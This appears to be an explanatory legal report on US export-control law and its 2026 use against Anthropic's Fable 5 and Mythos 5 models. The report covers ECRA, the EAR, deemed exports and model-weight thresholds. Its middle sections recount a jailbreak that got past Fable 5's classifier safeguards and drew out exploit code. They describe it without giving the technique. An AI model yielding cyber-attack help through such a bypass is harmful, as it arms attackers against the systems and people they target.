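# Export Controls on AI Models and Lists of Approved Users, Compared with AI Statutes in the US and the EU

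## What are export controls, and what would it mean to apply them to an AI model?

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or know-how can go to certain foreign countries, people or uses. In the United States, the State Department controls arms, while the Commerce Department controls a much wider class of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, some chemicals and fast computer chips. In June 2026, Commerce used its power over dual-use items to restrict two AI models that Anthropic had already put on sale, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted the restriction later that month. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) counted this as the first use of export controls to govern access to an AI model.

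Congress and the Commerce Department wrote the rules behind that order before the technology existed, with machines, blueprints and source code in mind. Much of the later argument is about which of these, if any, an AI model resembles.

### From the statute to a license

The legal authority for these controls begins with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill and is codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. ECRA requires the President to control exports of items under US jurisdiction and some activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as work relating to missiles or foreign intelligence services. An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, so a computer file can be an item, just like a lathe.

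According to the U.S. Code, Congress's policy in the same act is to use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary to restrict exports of items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, or to serve foreign policy. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021) describes balancing security and competitiveness as a problem that Congress and the executive branch have struggled with for decades.

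The President acts through the Secretary of Commerce. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and another of dangerous foreign persons and end uses, requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, and can suspend or revoke them. The Secretary can also take any other necessary action that the law does not forbid. The Secretary delegates the daily work to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

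The EAR cover almost everything but require very little for most items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the phrase "subject to the EAR" to all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain American parts or derive from American technology. An office chair in Ohio is therefore subject to the EAR, but its owner needs a license to export it only if another part of the regulations requires one. Published information, published software, and the results of fundamental research mostly fall outside the EAR.

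Whether a shipment needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it, and what they will use it for, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security brochure for new exporters. A change in any one of these can change whether a license is required.

An exporter who needs a license applies to BIS, which charges no fee. Other agencies take part in the decision, and applicants have a right to know the reason for a refusal. The U.S. Code says BIS should generally finish within 30 days, but this is not a binding deadline. Under the Code, the maximum penalty for willfully exporting without a required license is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. Civil fines can reach $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and BIS can also bar the offender from exporting.

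### What counts as an export

The EAR definitions cover emails, conversations and documents on a screen as well as physical shipments. Many of the definitions date from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued to bring its vocabulary closer to the rules for arms. As an example, an imaginary Texas company builds chip-making machines and holds design files that it would need a license to export to any foreign country.

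| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | Anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee; also foreign governments and entities not organized under US law | A French engineer who works at the company on a temporary visa |
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, or making a deemed export | The company emails the design files to a customer in Canada |
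| Release | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either with that person in speech or writing | The French engineer studies the design files on a colleague's screen |
| Deemed export | A release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's home country | Because the engineer studies the files in Texas, the company has exported them to France |
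| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology or source code abroad to a national of a third country | The Canadian customer forwards the files to a supplier in India |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The Indian supplier hands the files to another Indian firm |

"Home country" here means the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines a foreign person by immigration status, so the French engineer stops being one on becoming a US permanent resident.

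Some of the exclusions matter for AI. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code (the human-readable text of a program) but not object code (the version that a machine runs). A transfer inside the United States to someone who is not a foreign person is not an export. In Part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security also excludes sending or storing unclassified files under strong end-to-end encryption, provided that nobody intentionally stores them in one of a group of countries under US arms restrictions. A company can therefore keep an encrypted copy of a controlled file on a server in Ireland, for example. But anyone who hands over the decryption key knowing that this will release the contents without a required permission needs the same permission for the key.

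### Lists, purposes and private letters

BIS has two main ways of deciding which transactions need a license, and the first is based on the item. The Commerce Control List has ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion systems, each divided into five groups, from equipment to technology. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In a January 2025 rule, the Biden administration created entry 4E091 for AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, though Part 734 on the agency's website still contained a provision based on 4E091 in August 2026. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and exporters can send them to most places without a license.

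A control list is convenient because exporters can look up whether an item is covered. But someone must first write each entry in technical terms precise enough to distinguish the dangerous item from similar harmless ones.

End-use and end-user controls, in Part 744 of the EAR, depend on an item's purpose or recipient, so they can apply to ordinary items. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses them against nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons projects, among others. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* reproduces the terms of section 744.22. Under that section, an exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR, even an office printer, if the exporter knows it is meant for military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or certain other countries. The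 Bureau reviews these license applications with a presumption of denial.

These controls normally depend on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. But BIS may have intelligence that no exporter could have, or may see a risk that no published rule covers yet. In those cases, it can send an is-informed letter to privately notify a single company that it now needs a license. The process works roughly as follows.

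1. BIS concludes that a kind of transaction carries too much risk of leading to one of the end uses in Part 744. The power is an old one. In the 2001 edition of the rules BXA, the agency's predecessor, could use it on finding an "unacceptable risk" that an item would go to specified nuclear activities.
2. BIS writes to the company and identifies the items and the destinations, customers or uses that concern it. ECRA provides for telling persons "individually by specific notice" that they need a license, and sections of Part 744 repeat the power for their own subjects, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) does for certain military end uses.
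3. The license requirement binds the company at once, even for an item that needed no license the day before. BIS publishes nothing. A competitor that has received no letter may be free to go on selling a similar product.
4. The company stops the transactions or applies for a license. If it carries on regardless, it risks the same penalties as for breaking a published rule.
5. BIS later withdraws the letter, leaves it in place, or replaces it with a public rule that binds everyone.

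BIS also sends milder notices. CM Trade Law's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists "red flag" and "supplier list" letters, which can warn a company about a foreign customer who is not on any public list and call for closer checks.

Before 2026, the best-known is-informed letters concerned chips. In 2022, BIS sent them to chip companies ahead of an October 7 rule imposing new license requirements on many chip-related exports and activities involving China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The lawyer in that article said BIS was increasingly using the letters to get ahead of its own rulemaking on emerging technologies, and complained that they cover items missing from the control list and treat companies unequally. That description seems fair, but it is also close to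 the purpose of the letters, which let BIS act on one known risk while it is still working out the general rule.

The chip letters required licenses for dealings with specific counterparties, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national anywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) therefore called the Anthropic letter familiar in form but unprecedented in breadth.

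### Weights, remote access and outputs

What would it mean to export a model? Suppose that a security analyst in Warsaw wants help from an American one.

The developer could send the weights to a server in Warsaw. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the complete working model, so anyone who has both and enough computing power can run it without the developer's involvement or consent. A file would cross a border, as the design files did when they went from Texas to Canada. Rozenshtein thinks export controls fit weights best because weights are the technology itself. But a company that sells access online keeps its weights on its own servers, so a control on weights alone would barely affect its customers. It would instead restrict the company's own foreign employees, through the deemed-export rule, and Rozenshtein notes that these may include the researchers the company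 needs to fix whatever flaw alarmed the government.

The analyst could instead use the model remotely, through a chat page or a programming interface (API). The model runs on the developer's servers, which receive the analyst's question and send back an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that such a user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and the central legal dispute over the June order is whether they can cover remote use of a model.

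The remaining possibility is that the model's answer is itself the export. If the analyst asks for a program that breaks into a certain kind of industrial controller, and the model writes one that works, then something potentially dangerous has gone to Poland even though the model never left the United States. Congress defined "technology" in ECRA to include information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Rozenshtein reads the matching language in the EAR as arguably broad enough to include some outputs, such as those that help someone build or use controlled hacking tools. This theory avoids the remote-access problem because the user clearly receives the output. It is also much narrower, since most answers are not necessary for building or using anything on the control list, and an answer that only repeats published information would seem to fall outside the EAR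 anyway. Someone would have to specify which outputs count, and the Harvard essay notes that the June letter named the two models but no category of output.

The choice between these meanings has large practical effects. A control on weights leaves every foreign subscriber connected. A control on outputs requires filters that block some answers and allow others, so it is only as good as the filters. A control on remote access cuts off foreign users altogether, even for harmless tasks such as help with a spreadsheet. If it applies by nationality, it covers a Polish student in Ohio as well as an analyst in Warsaw. It can also cut off Americans unintentionally. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so in June it switched both models off for everyone.

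### Statute, executive order, rule and letter

These instruments differ in who makes them, how long they take, and who can reverse them, but news reports tend to call them all "the government's order."

| Instrument | Who makes it | How fast | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Usually months or years | Congress, by another statute; a court, if the statute violates the Constitution |
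| Executive order | The President | As soon as the President signs | The same President or a successor; Congress, by statute; a court |
| BIS rule | BIS, under ECRA | Days or weeks if BIS is in a hurry | BIS, by another rule; Congress, by statute; a court, on limited grounds |
| Is-informed letter | BIS, under ECRA and the EAR | Immediately on notice | BIS, by another letter; Congress, by statute; a court, on limited grounds |

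An executive order is mainly an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and its authority over private companies must come from the Constitution or a statute. Executive Order 12981 of 1995, for example, sets out how agencies handle export license applications and settle their disagreements. Congress endorsed that procedure in ECRA but did not write it into the act.

BIS can issue rules unusually quickly. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must invite and consider comments on a proposed rule, and people harmed by the final rule can ask a court to set it aside as arbitrary. Congress exempted export-control functions from both provisions, though courts can still hear constitutional claims and, within limits, claims that an agency went beyond its statute. In September 2025, for example, BIS extended its restrictions on certain listed foreign entities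 to their affiliates, and in November 2025 it suspended the change for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), filed on November 5 and effective on November 9, prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, again without asking for comments first.

Even so, BIS has to publish a rule, and the President must notify two congressional committees before any amendment to the EAR. A letter to one company does not amend the EAR, so on its face it does not trigger the notification duty either. ECRA requires BIS to offer a formal hearing only before it imposes a civil fine, so a company that obeys its letter cannot request one. The company can apply for a license, ask BIS to reconsider, or sue on the limited grounds that remain.

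## What did the US government order in June 2026?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had released both models three days earlier, switched them off for all its customers that night. On June 26, Commerce let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. The public could use Fable 5 again from July 1.

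### From release to shutdown, June 9 to 12

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. On June 9, the company released Fable 5 to the general public but gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity work. When a Fable 5 user makes a request that looks like hacking, classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) block it, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead. Because only safeguards like these keep ordinary subscribers from using Mythos's hacking abilities, a jailbreak, or a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, could alarm the government.

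Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic and the administration also disagreed over who could use Mythos, an earlier model that Anthropic had introduced in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm once the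 government asked. SK Telecom, which some reports identified as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over foreign access to Mythos, a couple of weeks before imposing them (*They screwed us*, 2026).

The government seems to have known about the June 9 release in advance. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the date several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the launch.

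The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. Amazon reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan write that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

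The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 pm Eastern Time that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," with no further details. The letter came at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

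### What the letter required

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it and addressed it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It was an is-informed letter.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." BIS grants this kind of license in response to a specific application, unlike a standing exemption that any exporter can use.

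The other terms, as Cyber Security News (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, reports them, were these:

- The requirement covered deemed exports too, so Anthropic needed a license before its own foreign employees in the United States could have the models.
- The company had to apply through BIS's online licensing portal and mention the letter in its application.
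- The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.
- Failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties."

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a provision of ECRA on interim controls for emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had never used it before. The other is section 744.22 of the EAR, the military-intelligence rule described earlier. The letter accordingly cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Lawyers have disputed whether either power authorizes such an order.

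The letter gave few facts. Harvard Law Review points out that it did not explain what such users might do with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it gave no details of the national security concern. Officials named a jailbreak as the reason only in conversation with the company.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

The letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. In principle, the company could have kept its American customers and applied for licenses to serve everyone else.

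But Anthropic would have had to know who its customers were. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the order took effect immediately. An IP address gives a rough location, which is enough to block most users in Poland but not to identify a Polish student in Ohio. Asking for passports would not have been enough either, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person depends on immigration status, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check even nationality in real time.

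The same problem arose with business customers. If an American bank gives its staff an AI tool, some of the users are probably foreign nationals on work visas, and the bank's incorporation in the US does not change their status. Commerce seems to have recognized this later, since its June 26 letter expressly covered the foreign employees of the organizations it approved.

Each mistake carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic's only safe course that evening was to switch everything off. It is unclear whether the officials who chose a nationality rule foresaw this, but they had asked the company a few hours earlier to take both models down, so the outcome was the one they wanted.

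### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The fullest statement of the government's side came on June 13 from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council and used to be the administration's AI czar. Sacks said it was what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) compares his account with the company's.

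| Question | Sacks and officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did Amazon find? | A way through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities | A narrow bypass that turned up a few minor, already known flaws |
| Was it serious? | Yes: anything that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious | No: other public models find the same flaws without a bypass |
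| What did the government ask for? | That Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | That it take both models down within 90 minutes |
| How did the company respond? | "Dario refused," in Sacks's words | It explained why the finding did not show a flaw in the safeguards |
| What should have happened? | Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access, and the government acted "reluctantly" when it did not | The government should block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute |

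Anthropic seems to have declined to pull Fable 5 before the letter arrived. The official who spoke to Axios said so, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The claim that the company refused to *fix* the jailbreak is harder to accept, because the eventual fix was a newly trained classifier, which nobody could expect in 90 minutes. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had paused access while it worked, and that the company showed a "lack of seriousness."

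The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how dangerous the jailbreak was, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company later tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All of them could reproduce the most worrying item in Amazon's report, code showing how to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic's first statement, on June 12, had mentioned only the discovery of flaws, not this code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the order seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found.

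Testing whether weaker models can match the results in one report does not settle what a skilled attacker might get by developing the same technique further. Anthropic had itself said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and officials had about a day to decide whether the flaw was as narrow as the company said. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 can find the same bugs, because bypassing its guardrails would not give an attacker a model as capable as Mythos. Anthropic answers that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and the government has published nothing that contradicts this.

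The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion fits the letter better than the jailbreak does, because the letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence as its ground and restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Some commentators instead saw the order as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute, but Sacks denied that it was.

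At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was asked about Jassy's role. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI has tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers seem to have rated Fable 5's safeguards more highly than the order would suggest, although Anthropic does not say when they ran the tests.

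### Negotiation and partial release, June 13 to 26

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

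Two changes seem to have helped. The discussion moved from perfect guardrails to the particular jailbreak and a method for judging future ones, and Amodei stepped back. According to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), his hands-off role reduced friction, while Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials.

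Lutnick addressed his next letter, on June 26, to Brown. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main provision, under which Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations listed in the attached Annex A or to their foreign employees. Anthropic could also give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he did not say what the safeguards were. He reserved the right to change the list at any time.

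Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so for four days a French engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. This happened because the government was now deciding access by user, and it was willing to trust a known group with a powerful model before it would trust the whole public with a filtered version. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at first, after a request from the administration.

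### Withdrawal, and what Anthropic promised

The June 30 letter ended the license requirement for both models and all recipients. Commerce had already lifted it for a few users. Both times, it removed the requirement instead of granting licenses of the kind its first letter described.

Lutnick said the decision was based on Anthropic's commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the three in the letter: to look for and address security risks on its own initiative, to help officials develop protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce could reinstate the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments."

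The company's own announcement, published the same day, is more specific. On the jailbreak itself, it says that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users bear some of the cost. For the future, Anthropic promised the government:

- early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
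- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, along with the new safeguards built in response;
- staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
- help in developing a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

It is hard to tell how much of this was a condition of the withdrawal. Anthropic says the list mixes work it was already doing with new proposals. It had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years and had invited officials to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The most novel part may be a plan with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to score jailbreaks by severity. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If this scale had existed in June,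 the two sides could have argued about a jailbreak's score instead of whether it was "serious," though they might still have disagreed.

Lutnick announced on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," CyberScoop reported. By September, relations had improved enough that he told Axios the administration trusted the company: "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

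Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained restricted because Anthropic still limited it to selected partners, as it had from the start, and no longer because of an export order. Anthropic did not choose those partners entirely on its own. By June 30, it had restored access only to a set of US organizations, after the government approved this on June 26, and it said it was still coordinating with officials on extending access to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Its promise to work with the government on releases of current models may explain why it did not readmit all the partners.

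### What the government has not disclosed

The government had given no official explanation for the order a week after issuing it, according to a report on Rep. Liccardo's website. Since then, Lutnick and Kessler have defended the decision in general terms, but Commerce has not released the risk evaluation that Kessler described. The public does not know whether anyone in government tested the jailbreak before the letter went out, or what evidence officials had of Chinese access to Mythos. Amazon declines to discuss its conversations with the government.

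Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments in the settlement remain undisclosed, and that the June 30 letter sets no criteria for restoring the controls and does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers, who lost the models for 18 days, had no part in either decision. In August, a group of senators was still asking the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to models. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

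## Are model weights something export law can control?

Export law can control a file of model weights. The file is an item under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover almost every item in the United States, so a developer who sends it to a server in Warsaw has exported it. But the EAR's categories for intangible items predate large AI models, and the file's category determines whether giving it to a French engineer in California is also an export.

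### Software or technology?

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a "sequence of instructions" that a computer can carry out, directly or after conversion. It defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. The information can take almost any form, such as blueprints, formulae or tables.

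Source code and object code are both software. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that a compiler turns source code into object code.

Weights do not fit well anywhere in this scheme. A running language model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous table of numbers, the weights. The program turns the user's words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights many times, and turns the result back into words. The program is clearly software. The weights on their own do not instruct the processor to do anything, yet they determine nearly everything interesting about the model's behavior, as instructions do in an ordinary program.

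Weights are arguably technology, because nobody can operate the model without them and they are therefore information necessary for its operation. But people use them like software, which supports classifying them that way. They load the file and run it, and hardly anyone reads it to learn how to build something, as an engineer reads a blueprint.

Whether model weights count as object code makes little difference when they are shipped abroad, but it matters inside the United States because the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* excludes object code.

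| If weights count as | The developer sends the file to Warsaw | A French engineer receives the file in California |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Export to Poland | Deemed export to France |
| Source code | Export to Poland | Deemed export to France |
| Object code | Export to Poland | Not an export |

Suppose the government requires a license for every export of a model's weights. A French engineer who works with the weights has to stop that day if they count as technology, but can continue if they count as object code. The June 2026 letter covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Applying it to employees who handle the weights therefore depends on the assumption that weights are not object code.

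Model weights probably count as "technology" under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Harvard Law Review, although skeptical of the order as a whole, accepts that giving someone the weights is "probably a technology release." The definitions also support this reading, since a table of numbers is hard to describe as a sequence of instructions. But a lawyer for the engineer could reply that training produces machine-readable weights much as compiling produces object code, and that the EAR leave object code out of the deemed-export rule because people learn little from looking at it.

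### The 2025 answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, limited exports of advanced chips and created ECCN 4E091, which controls model weights as technology. The rule's introduction, however, describes AI models as "software programs."

Officials chose weights because they are the part of a model hardest to reproduce. Model designs are often public or possible to reverse engineer, while producing the weights of a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training. Someone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards more easily than someone who uses it through a chat page. A thief who copies the weights once can use the full model indefinitely and pass it on.

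The entry covered models that took at least 10^26 computational operations to train. BIS regarded this number as a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had comparable models, so a control would have achieved little.

It also covered only closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. A closed model was exempt if its training used less computing power than someone using published methods would need to match the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. The threshold depended partly on other companies, because a strong enough open-weight release, even from China, could free an American closed model from the license requirement. The exemption could only grow, because BIS specified that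 the threshold should not fall as training methods improved.

Developers could also build on open-weight models without the result falling under the entry, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computing power needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the mismatch never had to be resolved in practice.

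The rule required a license to export covered weights to any country, but with a large exception. According to the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a license. They could store the weights in those places or in most other countries, but not in China, Russia or others under US arms restrictions. Storage outside the United States and the 18 other places had to meet specified security standards.

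Poland was not among the 18. An American cloud company could therefore have held the weights in a sufficiently secure data center in Warsaw, while a Polish company would have needed a license to do the same. BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Polish company could still have used the model through an app or API, since the rule placed no new restrictions on that kind of access. BIS presented this as an advantage, because foreigners would benefit from American models while the weights stayed in secure places.

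The rule also exempted most employees from its license requirement, which did not apply to deemed exports to people who worked for companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 other places. BIS would not have needed this exemption if it had considered weights to be object code, so the exemption is good evidence that the agency did not read its own definitions that way. The June 2026 letter was unusual by comparison. Under the 2025 rule, the French engineer at an American laboratory could have worked with the weights without a license, and French subscribers could have used the model from Paris.

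#### Models trained abroad

American jurisdiction does not normally extend to a file that a foreign company creates in its own country. The Diffusion Rule covered some of these files through a foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment.

Under the rule, if a company in Brazil had trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the weights would have become subject to the EAR as well. The company would then have needed an American license to send its own weights to most customers in, say, Argentina. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware afterward would not have removed this requirement, because modified versions of covered weights stayed covered. BIS believed that no one could train a model of this size without advanced chips and related equipment, many of which derive from American technology.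 On that view, the rule would have covered a large share of the world's most powerful closed models.

In the rule, BIS also warned American cloud companies to be careful when helping a company from outside the favored countries train such a model on servers in the United States. If the customer later exported the weights without a license, the cloud company could be liable for aiding the violation. BIS advised cloud companies to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, either to apply for a license or to tell the customer that it had to.

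### Counting to 10^26

An operation here is a single multiplication or addition. A technical note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule shows how to count them for a very simple model with N weights:

1. To process one piece of data, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds up the results. That takes about 2N operations.
2. To learn from the result, it works backward through the model to find out how each weight should change. That takes about 4N.
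3. Each piece of training data therefore costs about 6N operations, and D pieces cost 6ND.

For a language model, D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in its training text. Imagine a company that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

This total is just under the line, and the company can send the weights to a customer in Warsaw. If it trains the same model on 50 trillion tokens instead, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and it needs a license that BIS would probably refuse. The model crosses the line at about 41.7 trillion tokens. Its abilities don't change sharply at that point, and the two versions would probably perform much alike.

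The company must also count fine-tuning and any other training after the main run, and the smaller version has room for only 4 × 10^24 more operations. The source of the training data can also affect the total. Suppose a fifth of the smaller version's training used unpublished text from the company's previous closed model, which took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Because that share is more than ten percent, the company must add the previous model's training to the total, which then reaches at least 1.46 × 10^26. Without this provision, a developer could train a huge private model and use its answers to teach a smaller one, which might be nearly as capable and could be exported freely.

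Researchers had warned that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated, though they mostly expected it to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU AI Act's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended updating the thresholds and using them alongside other measures.

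A fixed threshold can also cover too few models. In the 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that proprietary advances in algorithms had let developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing power. If such advances continue, a developer could train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations and send its weights abroad without a license.

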